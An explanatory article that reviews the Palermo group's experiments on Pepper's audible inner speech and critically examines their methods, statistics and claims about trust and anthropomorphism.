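# Arianna Pipitone's experiments on robot inner speech, trust and anthropomorphism

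## Robots that talk to themselves, and why this might affect trust

Robot inner speech is a technique in which a robot talks to itself aloud while it works, so that people nearby can hear how it decides what to do next. If someone asks for a napkin, the robot asks itself "Where is the napkin?", answers, and then moves its arm. Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella developed the technique at the University of Palermo in Italy, using Pepper, a small humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics. Pipitone wrote the software and ran the first experiment with it. Chella is a professor of robotics who directs the university's RoboticsLab and studies artificial consciousness, according to the University of Palermo's *Professor Antonio Chella* (2025). With psychologists at Palermo, they then tested their expectation that people would trust a robot more if they could hear its self-talk. *Robot's Inner Speech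 Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2024) compared the self-talking Pepper with one that spoke only to its partner. The self-talk made the robot seem more alive and more intelligent, but trust rose just as much without it.

### Inner speech in people

In people, inner speech is silent talk addressed to oneself. It can be a word or two or several full sentences, and it can be a monologue or a dialogue in which the person asks and answers their own questions. Inner speech does not include mental images, bodily sensations or wordless feelings.

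Psychologists long disagreed about where inner speech comes from. Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) describe three early accounts in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought inner speech was ordinary speech that a child gradually reduces to a whisper and then to silence. Jean Piaget noticed that children talk to themselves while they play, but he thought this talk had no particular function and was simply replaced by social language. Lev Vygotsky, whose account the Palermo group follows, thought that talking to oneself helps a person plan and control their own behaviour. In his account, a caregiver first talks a child through a task, and the child then gives itself the same sort of instructions, at first out loud and later silently.

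Children's audible self-talk, which psychologists call private speech, is most frequent at about three to four, drops off at about six to seven and is mostly silent by about ten, according to *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020). Many adults still talk to themselves aloud when they are alone and looking for something.

Some experimental evidence supports Vygotsky's view that inner speech helps people direct their thinking and behaviour. When researchers block inner speech by keeping a person's speech system busy with something irrelevant, people respond more impulsively on tests of self-control and take longer to switch between tasks. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that inner speech also has a bad side. Anxious rumination takes the form of inner speech, and according to one leading theory, hallucinated voices are inner speech that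 the person fails to recognise as their own.

Pepper's self-talk is closer to the private speech of a four-year-old than to an adult's silent monologue. Chella and colleagues make the same distinction. Their design has a silent mode, in which a sentence loops back inside the software, and an audible mode, in which the robot speaks the sentence and picks up the sound. They mostly call both "inner speech". Only the audible mode matters for trust, because bystanders can't hear the silent one.

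### How the loop works

The design is based on the phonological loop, part of the psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of human memory. In this model, a person trying to remember a phone number uses an inner ear, which holds a sound for a second or two, and an inner voice, which repeats the sound before it fades. Chella and colleagues built a version of the loop for a robot in which each pass brings up something new from memory instead of only repeating the same sound.

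Their worked example has a robot facing a table with fruit and cutlery on it:

1. The camera picks up an apple, and the perception software turns the image into words: "apple", "round", "green".
2. The words queue up in the inner ear, and the first in line, "apple", goes through. From here on the software treats it exactly as if a person in the room had said "apple".
3. A control unit in working memory looks the word up in long-term memory. Part of that memory is declarative, meaning that it holds facts, such as which things are fruits and which are cutlery. The lookup yields a sentence: "apple is a fruit".
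4. The robot says the sentence and hears it, and the sentence becomes the next input.
5. The new input triggers another lookup. Oranges are fruits too, so the robot produces "orange is a fruit" and starts to search the table for an orange.
6. The camera finds one, which puts the word "orange" into the inner ear, and the loop goes round again. This time it produces "knife".

The step to the orange comes from a hand-coded rule to look for other members of a category when one is present. The step to the knife comes from lists of things that tend to appear together, which the system stored during training. Chella and colleagues proposed the whole design as a route to machine self-awareness, an idea that the later trust studies do not test.

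*What robots want?* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) describes a version of inner speech for the robot Pepper that runs on ACT-R, software that cognitive scientists use to model human thinking. Its declarative memory holds facts and pairs of linked sentences. When Pepper hears itself say the first sentence of a pair, a rule retrieves the second and Pepper says it. That sentence may also be the first of another pair. If several sentences could follow, the software favours the one it has used most in that session, so the robot does not contradict itself from one minute to the next. The loop stops when no rule issues another command to speak.

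People wrote all of the robot's inner speech in advance, and the robot learns no new sentences. In one sample monologue, a person asks for a book and Pepper tells itself, "My grippers are too little for keeping the book". A turn later it adds, "I hope the human will have understanding for my fix!" Freethink's *We can now hear an AI robot's thought process* points out that the researchers learned nothing from these explanations that they had not put in, though the monologue can pass for spontaneous thought.

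In this version, the rules that pick the robot's next sentence also start its arm, and a retrieved sentence can change what the robot does next, so a listener hears part of the actual process behind its behaviour. This is less clearly true of the trust experiments in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), which used a simplified design where each event called up a fixed script.

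### Trust, and two ways of raising it

The Palermo group takes its definition of trust from the human factors researchers Lee and See, who wrote about people and automated machines in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. By this definition, someone who risks nothing by relying on a robot has no need to trust it, however much they like it.

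More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it for things it cannot do, which the literature calls misuse. Disuse is when people trust a good machine too little, leave it switched off and do worse without it. In aviation, both can end in a crash. A technique that raises trust regardless of the robot's abilities could therefore reduce disuse but increase misuse. Chella and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write that audible self-talk should let a user assign the correct level of trust to the robot.

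The argument also relies on the terms transparency and anthropomorphism. Transparency is how far a person can follow what a robot is doing and why. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human, and small cues can prompt it. In one experiment that Geraci and colleagues cite, people found a robot more human-like when it gestured as it spoke, and the effect was larger when the gestures only partly matched the words. In another, people attributed more of a mind to a robot when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors.

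Geraci and colleagues argue that audible self-talk should raise trust in both ways. One is through transparency. A person working beside the robot hears its goals, reasons and plan, so they can form an accurate picture of how it works and predict what it will do, which makes it easier to rely on. If the robot makes a mistake, the person has heard what led up to it and may forgive it sooner. A 2006 study by Kim and Hinds offers some indirect support for this last step, as people blamed a robot less for unexpected behaviour when it explained itself.

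Inner speech may also raise trust by making a robot seem more human, which doesn't require people to understand the robot. People talk to themselves, and doing so suggests planning, memory and self-control, the sort of abilities people use to judge whether something has a mind. A robot that talks to itself should therefore seem more human, and people tend to trust human-like machines more. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a more human-like interface more than a plain one, even though both gave the same information and were equally reliable.

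That last finding supports the argument, but it also raises a concern about whether people's trust is calibrated to a machine's reliability. If two machines are equally reliable and people trust one more because it seems human, the extra trust isn't based on what the machine can do.

Self-talk can make a robot seem more human without making it more transparent. In Pepper's monologue about the book, the remark about its grippers gives a reason that a listener can use. The hope for human understanding gives no information about the robot's next move, though it probably does more to make Pepper sound like a person. Transparency can also make a robot seem less human. Geraci and colleagues cite a study by van Straten and colleagues in which children who learned that a robot lacked human psychological abilities saw it as less human and trusted it less. Geraci and colleagues take this as a sign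 that transparency affects anthropomorphism, but they go on to suggest that transparency may increase it, which is the opposite of what happened in that study. Whether self-talk raises or lowers human likeness and trust presumably depends on what the robot says about itself.

Another difficulty with the transparency route is that it does not obviously require *self*-talk. The robot in the Kim and Hinds study explained itself to people. If trust comes from understanding, a robot that gives its partner its reasons should do about as well as one that says them aloud to itself.

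Geraci and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and at the time nobody had tested whether robot inner speech affects trust. They add that self-talk might also increase trust by making the robot better at its job, since people trust machines that perform well. The group's first published experiment bears on whether self-talk improves performance.

### Setting a table with Pepper

For their 2021 study in *iScience*, Pipitone and Chella had Pepper set a lunch table with a human partner. The two faced each other across the table, with a smaller table of utensils at the robot's side. The plastic cutlery was glued to sponges so that Pepper could grip it. The software contained simple etiquette rules, such as placing the fork to the left of the plate and the napkin on the plate.

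The partner worked through 30 requests with the robot's inner speech switched on and the same 30 with it switched off. Ten of the 30 were straightforward. The other 20 involved a conflict, because the request broke an etiquette rule, the partner asked for something already on the table, or the robot had a fault such as an overheated arm. Pipitone and Chella set the requests beforehand and simulated the faults in software.

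In the napkin dilemma, the partner tells Pepper to place the napkin on the fork. With inner speech on, Pepper repeats the order to itself, asks itself what the etiquette requires, and answers that the position breaks the rule because the napkin belongs on the plate. It then apologises to the partner and asks whether that is really what they want. When the partner says yes, the software raises the benefit value it assigns to the action, and Pepper announces that it prefers to follow the partner's desire. It starts to move 67 seconds after the request. With inner speech off, the software detects the same mismatch with the etiquette, but by default the robot either does not act or puts the napkin on the fork without comment.

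Over all the trials, the two conditions compare as follows.

| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the partner rated transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time spent on conflicts | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time from request to start of action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

Press reports correctly say that the robot succeeded in 26 trials with inner speech and 18 without it, but Freethink wrongly describes all 30 trials as dilemmas. Ten involved no conflict, so the robot must have succeeded in at least eight conflict trials without inner speech.

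Pipitone and Chella count a trial as a success if the robot starts the right movement routines without breaking the rules, even if its hand then drops the napkin. But in the napkin trial the self-talking robot did break the rule, with its partner's permission, and they still recorded a success. When the quieter robot put the napkin on the fork, they recorded a failure. This is defensible, because checking before breaking a rule is better behaviour than breaking it unasked, but it means the completion score partly depends on whether the robot asked.

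The robot's question to its partner is outer speech, meaning speech addressed to someone else, rather than inner speech, and the comparison robot had no way to ask it. The same difference affects the trials in which the partner requests a fork that is already on the table. The self-talking Pepper asks what the partner wants, the partner asks for a glass instead, and the trial counts as complete. The other Pepper explains why it cannot pick up the fork, and stops. A robot that skipped the monologue and just asked "Are you sure?" would probably have completed many of the same trials in a fraction of the time. The experiment did not test such a robot, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the self-talk.

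Preparation may also have favoured the self-talking version. Pipitone and Chella ran it 70 times in simulation and 20 times on the real robot, adjusting the model along the way, and reached success rates of 87 and 90 percent. They describe no such tuning for the version without inner speech. In the main experiment, the self-talking version succeeded 26 out of 30 times, or 87 percent, which is about what one would expect after this preparation.

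The only measure of transparency was a TRUE or FALSE mark the partner gave after each trial for whether the robot's behaviour seemed traceable, meaning that they believed it could be reproduced. Nobody tested this belief, for instance by having the partner predict Pepper's next move. The fork trial is odd here too, because the partner marked it as not transparent even though the quieter robot stated its reason for stopping. Pipitone and Chella call the advantage of inner speech on this measure obvious, and in a way it is, since a robot that narrates its steps will seem easier to follow.

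The largest weakness is that "the partner" throughout was a single participant, who went through both conditions and so met every request twice. The 60 trials provide some evidence of how the software behaves, but the 60 transparency ratings all reflect one person's opinion.

In ANSA's *First robot that thinks out loud built in Italy* (2021), a news agency story about the study, Chella said that a robot with a sort of thought could help in "creating the right level of trust". But the experiment did not measure trust. The participant filled in no trust questionnaire and had nothing to lose if the napkin ended up in the wrong place. Better performance might lead people to trust a robot more, as Geraci and colleagues supposed, but people might equally lose patience with a robot that takes a minute to start moving. To find out, the group had to test Pepper with more people and ask them.

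## The table-setting experiment and its first results without a control group

In 2021, Pipitone and colleagues tested Pepper with 27 volunteers. They had planned for one group to hear the robot's inner speech and a control group to hear only its outer speech. The pandemic slowed the study before they had recruited the control group, so the results they published that year come only from people who heard inner speech.

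### A table on a tablet

To limit contact with shared objects during the pandemic, the group also replaced the real plates and cutlery of the earlier experiment with pictures on a 15-inch tablet. At the start, the utensils lie scattered across the screen, and black dots on the tablecloth mark the places to fill. The participant can drag an item to a dot or have Pepper move it on the screen by picking a request, such as "Place the napkin", from a list at the side. The list is fixed, so everyone can make the same requests. After about 15 minutes, Pepper tells the participant that the session is over.

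Participants do not see the etiquette rules until the end, when Pepper lists the items in the right place. In their later paper on the same task, Pipitone and colleagues explain that they wanted people to question their own knowledge of table-setting and perhaps let the robot's speech influence them. Participants therefore have some reason to rely on Pepper, which has the rules when they may not know them. But as in the earlier experiment, they lose nothing if an item ends up in the wrong place.

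The app recorded where participants put each item, so the group could have counted how often participants gave way when Pepper objected. That would have been a direct sign of whether they relied on the robot, but the group published only questionnaire answers. The group also states that using a virtual table did not affect the results, though it did not compare the virtual table with a real one.

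### The knife example

Pepper says the most when a participant breaks an etiquette rule or asks for something already on the table. In an example from Pipitone and colleagues, a participant called Bill asks Pepper to put the knife to the left of the plate. Pepper first tells itself that Bill either doesn't know where the knife goes or wants to test it. It then asks itself, "Should I put the knife to the left of the plate?", and objects that the knife goes on the right. Finally, it asks Bill whether he really wants to break the rule.

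If Bill says yes, Pepper tells itself, "I don't want to disappoint him", and then tells Bill it will put the knife where he wants it. If he says no, it tells him it will put the knife in the proper place. It then warns itself that the knife is dangerous, reminds itself that a knife can't hurt a robot, and reports to Bill that the knife is on the right.

Only some of these sentences are useful to the listener, as in the monologue about the book. Bill learns from Pepper's objection where the knife belongs, which isn't mentioned in the question addressed to him, but the remark about danger is just a joke. If people trust Pepper more after listening to it, the reason could be the useful information or the joke.

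Both groups were meant to hear the same outer speech, so the control group's Pepper would also ask Bill whether he wanted to break the rule. This fixes a problem with the earlier experiment at the real table, where only the self-talking robot could ask its partner what they wanted.

Participants also needed to know when Pepper was talking to itself. For inner speech, the software doubles Pepper's voice and changes its melody and volume, to suggest that the robot is thinking. The lights in Pepper's eyes and shoulders turn from white to rainbow colours, and Pepper keeps still, whereas it gestures when it talks to its partner. In outer speech, Pepper gives objective feedback in short, formal sentences. Its inner speech is informal and includes personal statements and comments on what the participant has done, some of them ironic or sarcastic.

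These cues make the two kinds of speech easy to tell apart, but they also mean that inner speech combines several things. People who hear it meet a robot that talks more, jokes, has an odd second voice and lights up in colours, while the planned control group would hear and see none of this. A difference between the groups would therefore not prove that self-address mattered, because a robot that made the same friendly remarks directly to Bill might have had the same effect.

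### Why Pepper used a fixed script

As before, people wrote all of Pepper's sentences in advance, but the software now picks them in a simpler way, using a lookup table instead of the original design's network of linked concepts. The software assigns a number to every event on the tablet and to each request on the list. Touching a plate, dragging it and letting go are three separate events. The software looks up the number to find a sentence. Pepper says the sentence and hears it, and the software then looks up that sentence to find the next one.

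Pipitone and colleagues scripted Pepper's remarks so that every participant would get the same stimulus. If Pepper had composed its own, it might have been wittier with some participants than with others, making their ratings hard to compare. With the script, the same event always starts the same dialogue, though sessions still differ because participants who misplace more items hear more objections.

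The experiment therefore tests only how people react to hearing self-talk, not whether the talk reports how the robot decides. The software retrieves the line "I don't want to disappoint him" because Bill said yes, although it sounds as if Pepper has weighed his feelings against the etiquette. Someone who takes the line as an account of the robot's reasoning is mistaken, and if they trust Pepper more because of it, their trust is no better calibrated than before.

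Scripted studies are good for isolating one design feature, but they also leave out misheard words, delays and misunderstandings, as Heron and Lau (2026) point out in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their small pilot study, a robot held conversations without a script or a hidden human operator. People trusted it more when it offered help and encouragement unprompted, but this advantage shrank as spoken communication got worse. Any benefit of self-talk could shrink in the same way, since a robot that misheard Bill would reason aloud about the wrong request.

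### What the questionnaires measured

Participants answered the questionnaires online before the session and again 15 days after the first round. Pipitone and colleagues do not say when in those 15 days the session took place, so it is unclear how well people remembered Pepper when they rated it the second time.

The group measured trust with a short form of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, be reliable, follow directions or act consistently, and their answers give a score from 0 to 100. The Palermo version has 15 items. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), the scale's author reports a 14-item short form but identifies only 11 of the items, so it is hard to know exactly which questions the participants answered.

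The 11 known items include how often the robot will communicate with people and how often it will provide feedback. A robot that narrates everything it does could score higher on these without anyone being more willing to rely on it. Most of the items are predictions about the robot's performance, which is close to what people mean by reliability, but none measures whether someone would depend on the robot when they had something to lose.

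The Godspeed questionnaire measures people's impressions of the robot with 24 pairs of opposite words, each rated from 1 to 5. The anthropomorphism scale includes machinelike versus humanlike, the animacy scale includes dead versus alive, and the perceived intelligence scale includes foolish versus sensible. The other two scales are likeability and perceived safety. For perceived safety, people rate how anxious, agitated or surprised they feel.

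Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced the questionnaire in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. They recommend checking how strongly the anthropomorphism and animacy scores correlate, because the two scales overlap and both include the pair artificial versus lifelike. They also advise using the scores to compare robots and not as absolute values, and they caution that small samples may miss small differences. The Palermo group did not report the correlation between the two scales. Because the scales overlap, a rise in both is partly the same result counted twice.

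The Self-Talk Scale measures the participant's own self-talk, not the robot's. As *Individual Differences in Self-Talk Frequency* describes it, people rate how often they talk to themselves in 16 situations, each starting with "I talk to myself when…". The situations cover self-criticism, self-praise, planning what to do and going over conversations with others. Pipitone and colleagues included the scale because they expected people who often talk to themselves to respond more strongly to a robot that does the same.

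None of the three questionnaires measures transparency, one of the two ways the group expected self-talk to raise trust. A few trust items come close, such as the one on whether the robot is predictable, but a total score cannot show what they contributed. As in the earlier experiment, nobody asked participants to predict Pepper's next move.

### The 2021 results

Trust and most of the impressions rose. The table below gives trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other measures on scales from 1 to 5. The t value is the average change divided by its standard error, which is larger when people's changes vary more or when there are fewer people. The table omits minus signs.

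| Measure | Before | After | t value | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 65.70 | 68.91 | 2.06 | Yes |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.70 | 3.31 | 4.20 | Yes |
| Animacy | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 | Yes |
| Likeability | 4.10 | 4.30 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.90 | 4.19 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Perceived safety | 4.07 | 4.04 | 0.26 | No |

With 27 participants, the test has 26 degrees of freedom, for which Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives a threshold of 2.056 at the usual 5 percent level. The paper wrongly marks likeability as significant, since its t value of 1.40 is well below that threshold. It is also below the 1.706 threshold for a one-tailed test, which checks only for a rise.

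The result for trust is borderline. Pipitone and colleagues predicted a rise, so a one-tailed test would be defensible, and trust would pass it comfortably. But they ran six tests without correcting for the number, which raises the chance of a false positive. Under a standard correction for six tests, the threshold would be above 2.78, and neither trust nor perceived intelligence would reach it. Anthropomorphism and animacy would pass easily.

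The rise in trust was also small, at about three points out of 100, or less than half the standard deviation between participants before the session. Anthropomorphism and animacy each rose by about 0.6 on a five-point scale, a much clearer change. How often people talk to themselves in daily life made no significant difference to the change in trust, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

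The trust figure is also hard to reconcile with the later paper, in which Pipitone and colleagues report on 33 people who heard inner speech. If these include the original 27, as seems likely, the two sets of averages should be close. They are close for trust before the session and for the Godspeed scales, but average trust after the session is 74.48 in the later paper, compared with 68.91 in the earlier one. The six extra people would have had to average about 99.5 out of 100 to raise it that much. The later paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the samples overlap less than they seem to, or the group scored the second questionnaire differently.

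### Why the rise may have nothing to do with inner speech

Even a large rise in trust would not have shown that inner speech caused it. Pipitone and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that, without a control group, they cannot separate the effect of inner speech from that of simply interacting with the robot. They are less careful in the abstract, where they present the results as suggesting that inner speech influences trust.

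Campbell and Stanley (1966), in their textbook on research design, classed studies that test one group before and after a treatment as "pre-experimental". People often change between two measurements for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of patients on waiting lists for depression treatment, who improved by an average of 10 to 15 percent before they received any.

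In Palermo, meeting Pepper could by itself explain the change in scores. None of the participants in the later paper had seen or interacted with a robot in person before the study. One of the anthropomorphism items is whether Pepper moved rigidly or elegantly, which participants could only guess before the session but could remember afterwards. The two scores therefore compare an expectation with an impression, and the difference may only mean that Pepper was better than people expected.

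Pipitone and colleagues do not say whether participants saw a picture or a description of Pepper when they first answered, so it is unclear what they had in mind. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson, 2022), online participants first rated a still image of a robot and then a video of it. Trust barely changed when the robot behaved properly, so a rise in trust between ratings is not inevitable. But these participants only watched a robot, while those in Palermo worked with one for a quarter of an hour.

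Krantz and colleagues also found that people rated a talking robot as more animate, likeable and intelligent than a silent one, even though the talking robot only recited facts about objects and never talked to itself. The comparison is rough because the two robots appeared in separate experiments with different cover stories. Still, it suggests that Pepper's outer speech could have produced some of the increase in its animacy and intelligence ratings.

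Studies of people who play a game with Pepper are a closer match. In Yaseen and Lohan (2018), *Playing Pairs with Pepper*, ten people played a picture-matching game in which they could ask the robot for help. Pepper had no inner speech, yet average trust rose from 2.8 to 3.9 and human-likeness from 2 to 3.2. Both changes were narrowly significant. The group was even smaller than the one in Palermo.

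Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, repeated the game with more people and varied how often the robot made mistakes. Trust was again higher after the game than before it. The error rate by itself did not significantly affect the rise, and one of the largest increases was for a Pepper that gave wrong help half the time. The groups were small, so that increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a three-point rise in trust after a quarter of an hour with a robot that set the table correctly.

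## The comparison with a control group

The group later recruited the missing control participants and published the full comparison online in May 2023 in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. The 51 participants, mostly engineering and psychology students at Palermo, set the virtual table with Pepper. With 33 of them, the robot talked to itself as well as to its partner, while the other 18 heard only outer speech.

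The researchers had four hypotheses. People who heard the robot's inner speech would gain more trust in it than the controls, and their Godspeed ratings would improve more. The effect would be stronger in people who often talk to themselves. Finally, trust and impressions would improve whichever version of the robot people met.

| Measure | With inner speech, before to after | Outer speech only, before to after | Extra gain with inner speech | p value |
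|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 65.58 to 74.48 | 67.78 to 76.41 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.67 to 3.28 | 2.78 to 2.98 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Animacy | 3.20 to 3.76 | 3.46 to 3.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeability | 4.07 to 4.29 | 4.03 to 4.10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.89 to 4.18 | 4.16 to 4.02 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Perceived safety | 3.91 to 3.97 | 3.98 to 3.98 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The p values come from testing the Time × Group interaction, which shows whether one group changed more than the other. Each p value is the probability of a difference in change at least as large as the one observed if inner speech had no effect.

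### No sign of extra trust

Trust rose by 8.91 points with inner speech and by 8.63 without it. The difference between these increases is tiny compared with the variation between people (F = 0.01), and the control group ended with the higher average trust score.

This result can mean that inner speech has no effect on trust, or that the study was too small to detect one. The published figures are enough to calculate a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the extra gain. Individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points across the two groups, so the standard error of the gap is 10.5 × √(1/33 + 1/18), or about 3.1 points. Multiplying this by 2.01, the usual factor for a sample of this size, gives a margin of 6.2 points. The interval therefore runs from about −5.9 to +6.5 points.

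An extra gain of ten points is therefore very unlikely, but one of three or four points is quite possible, and so is a loss of the same size. The entire rise in 2021 was three points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra gain that small, the researchers would have needed roughly 190 people in each condition. Pipitone and colleagues conclude that inner speech plays no specific role in improving trust, but a study of 51 people is too small to establish that.

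Pipitone and her colleagues also report that people's own self-talk made no difference, but they tested this only indirectly. They had hypothesized that people who often talk to themselves would respond more strongly to the robot's inner speech. Testing this would have meant comparing frequent self-talkers across the two groups. Instead, they entered each person's self-talk score as a background variable for both groups together, which checks whether frequent self-talkers changed more overall.

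### How solid the other two results are

Animacy rose by 0.56 with inner speech and by 0.05 without it. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.28 with inner speech and fell by 0.13 without it. Pipitone and colleagues conclude that these results confirm their hypothesis, although the hypothesis covered all five Godspeed scales and the other three showed no significant difference.

The evidence is weak even for these two. If inner speech affected nothing, six independent tests would still produce at least one p value under 0.05 about 26 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.008 here. Neither result meets that threshold. The correction is strict, especially when the measures overlap, but even without it the p value for intelligence is only just below 0.05.

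The controls also gave Pepper higher ratings for animacy and intelligence before anyone had met it. Unusually high first ratings tend to fall back towards the average the second time, so the controls would probably have gained less even if inner speech had no effect. After the session, the people who had heard inner speech rated Pepper only 0.25 higher on animacy and 0.16 higher on intelligence, and neither difference is significant by itself. Adjusting for the starting scores, using the published averages and standard deviations, changes the p values to about 0.07 for animacy and 0.11 for intelligence.

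The extra gain was 0.41 for both anthropomorphism and perceived intelligence. The gain in anthropomorphism falls short of significance only because people's ratings of it changed less consistently, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that inner speech made Pepper seem more intelligent but not more human-like.

It is also unclear whether the questionnaire can distinguish "more alive" from "more human-like". In *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, Ho and MacDorman (2017) note that the anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability scales had correlations of 0.67 to 0.89 in their earlier work, and suggest that the scales may not measure distinct concepts. That earlier work covered a wide range of robots and animated characters, which tends to raise correlations, so the scales may overlap less when everyone rates the same Pepper robot.

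The questionnaire itself is also weak. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) rates it at 23 percent against a checklist for developing scales. According to the database, the original paper included no test of validity and no factor analysis, the usual way to find out which items belong together. The Palermo ratings are therefore better evidence for a general increase in how lifelike Pepper seemed than for a change in one particular impression but not another.

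### Why trust rose in both groups

Pipitone and colleagues offer two explanations for the trust result. The first is that the novelty of meeting a robot for the first time may have masked the slight difference between the two versions of Pepper. The second is that the task involved no risk.

Some evidence suggests that a first meeting with a robot raises trust. Elias and Galvez Trigo (2024), in *Unveiling Trust Dynamics with a Mobile Service Robot*, had people use a one-armed robot to move a piece of fruit between two tables. The participants watched it run a program, guided its arm by hand and steered it with a joystick. Their trust in the robot rose, most of all among those with no experience of robotics.

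Pipitone and colleagues also cite Sanders, MacArthur and colleagues (2017), who found that people with prior experience of robots trusted a robot more after watching it complete a task, though not all of their results were significant. But this is evidence that familiarity raises trust, rather than novelty. A rise caused by excitement should fade once the robot is no longer new, while a rise caused by familiarity should last. Participants in Palermo had only one session with Pepper, so the study can't show which kind of rise occurred.

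Novelty also doesn't easily explain the pattern across the scales. If the novelty of a first meeting masked the difference between the two Peppers on trust, it should have done the same for animacy and intelligence, but the controls' ratings on those scales barely changed. For the explanation to hold, novelty would have to affect trust but not the other scales, or the differences in animacy and intelligence would have to be due to chance.

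The absence of risk matters under the group's definition of trust, which requires a person to be vulnerable. But people can report different levels of trust in two robots without being in danger. In the pilot study by Heron and Lau, participants solved puzzles to find a missing laboratory robot, and the worst that could happen was failure. They still reported more trust in the robot that offered unprompted help, although they were no more accurate with it.

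Those participants needed their robot, however, whereas Pepper's partners could have set the table by themselves. In one puzzle, only the robot had the answer to which of 24 suspects was guilty, and participants could ask it only yes-or-no questions. Dependence on the robot may therefore matter more than danger, but the evidence is limited because dropouts disrupted the random assignment in Heron and Lau's study too.

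A simpler possibility is that the control group's Pepper already told people most of what they needed to know. It responded to everything they did and asked before breaking a rule. The inner speech added a few reasons, but also many comments and jokes. If trust comes from understanding what a robot is doing, the inner speech could not add much to it.

### Whether the rise is real

One of the two main findings Pipitone and colleagues report is that interacting with a social robot increases trust, with or without inner speech. The rise is statistically clear, with an average gain of five times its standard error in one group and three times in the other. But no group answered the questionnaires twice without meeting Pepper, so the claim that the meeting caused the rise has the same weakness as the 2021 results. People may answer a questionnaire differently the second time, or guess that the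 researchers hope to see trust grow, although repetition alone had little effect in the video experiments by Krantz and colleagues.

Trust also did not rise in everyone, although Pipitone and colleagues imply that it did when they write that it increased in "all participants". The gain averaged about nine points with a standard deviation of ten or more, so roughly one person in five probably trusted Pepper less afterwards.

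The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the average trust score after the session does not fit the one that Pipitone and colleagues reported in 2021. If the 33 people who heard inner speech were the original 27 and six more, the six would have needed almost perfect scores. Six scores that high would have raised the group's standard deviation to at least 13.5, but the reported figure is 10.16. So the larger sample cannot be the smaller one plus six people if both were scored the same way.

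The Godspeed averages, however, fit this overlap easily. The six extra people would need to have given Pepper ordinary average ratings, between 3.1 and 4.2, after the session.

This arithmetic does not reveal the cause. If Pipitone and colleagues changed how they scored the second trust questionnaire for all participants, some of the nine-point rise could come from the scoring, but the comparison between the groups would still be valid. If they changed the scoring for only one group, the comparison would be invalid too. They offer their data on request, so other researchers could check.

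### How comparable the groups were

According to the 2023 paper, Pipitone's team assigned participants to the two conditions at random. But in 2021 the team had already tested 27 people with inner speech and had not yet recruited any controls. If those 27 are among the 33 in the inner-speech group, as the Godspeed averages suggest, then at most six people in that group can have been randomly assigned. The two groups would also have taken part at different times, so anything that changed in between, including the pandemic, could have affected the results.

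Pipitone and colleagues say the group sizes were unequal because many controls dropped out after the first questionnaire. They do not say how many left or how those who left had rated Pepper. If the least interested left, the 18 who stayed may have been unusually ready to trust a robot, which could hide an advantage of inner speech. If people left for unrelated reasons, such as exams, the dropouts would bias the comparison less.

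The controls who stayed had an average age of 21.8, compared with 26.8 in the inner-speech group. Thirteen of the 18 controls were men, compared with 16 of the 33 participants who heard inner speech. The published analysis does not adjust for either difference. Age may have mattered, since Elias and Galvez Trigo found larger increases in trust among older participants. That would have favoured the inner-speech group, so its lack of any extra gain is slightly stronger evidence against an effect of inner speech.

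### What came with the inner speech

Even perfectly matched groups would not have shown that self-address made Pepper seem more alive, because self-address came with extra talk, jokes, lights and a second voice. When discussing the ratings, Pipitone and colleagues themselves point to Pepper's ironic and sarcastic comments and how it shares its thoughts and emotions. They add that hearing Pepper's thoughts may have helped people understand the robot.

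An experiment without self-talk produced a similar result. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues showed 92 people online videos of two simulated robots playing a harder version of noughts and crosses (*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2022). Both robots chose their moves with the same program. One gave a reason for each move, such as blocking its opponent, while the other only announced the move. People rated the explaining robot as livelier and more human-like.

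The explaining robots scored significantly higher on animacy than the blue robots that only announced their moves, but not significantly higher than the red ones. The difference in human-likeness was significant only after the researchers pooled the robots. Still, the results suggest that plain explanations can make a robot seem more alive without self-address, jokes or coloured lights.

To separate these influences, the Palermo group would need to test more versions of Pepper. The most useful would make the same remarks, jokes included, but address them to Bill in its normal voice with its normal white lights. If people found this Pepper just as lively, the effect would not depend on the robot talking to itself. Another version could use the double voice and rainbow lights to talk for just as long about something unrelated to the table, which would show how much the extra talk and the display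 contribute. A Pepper that muttered only its reasons, without irony, would help to separate the effect of transparency from that of charm.

### Rated intelligence and actual competence

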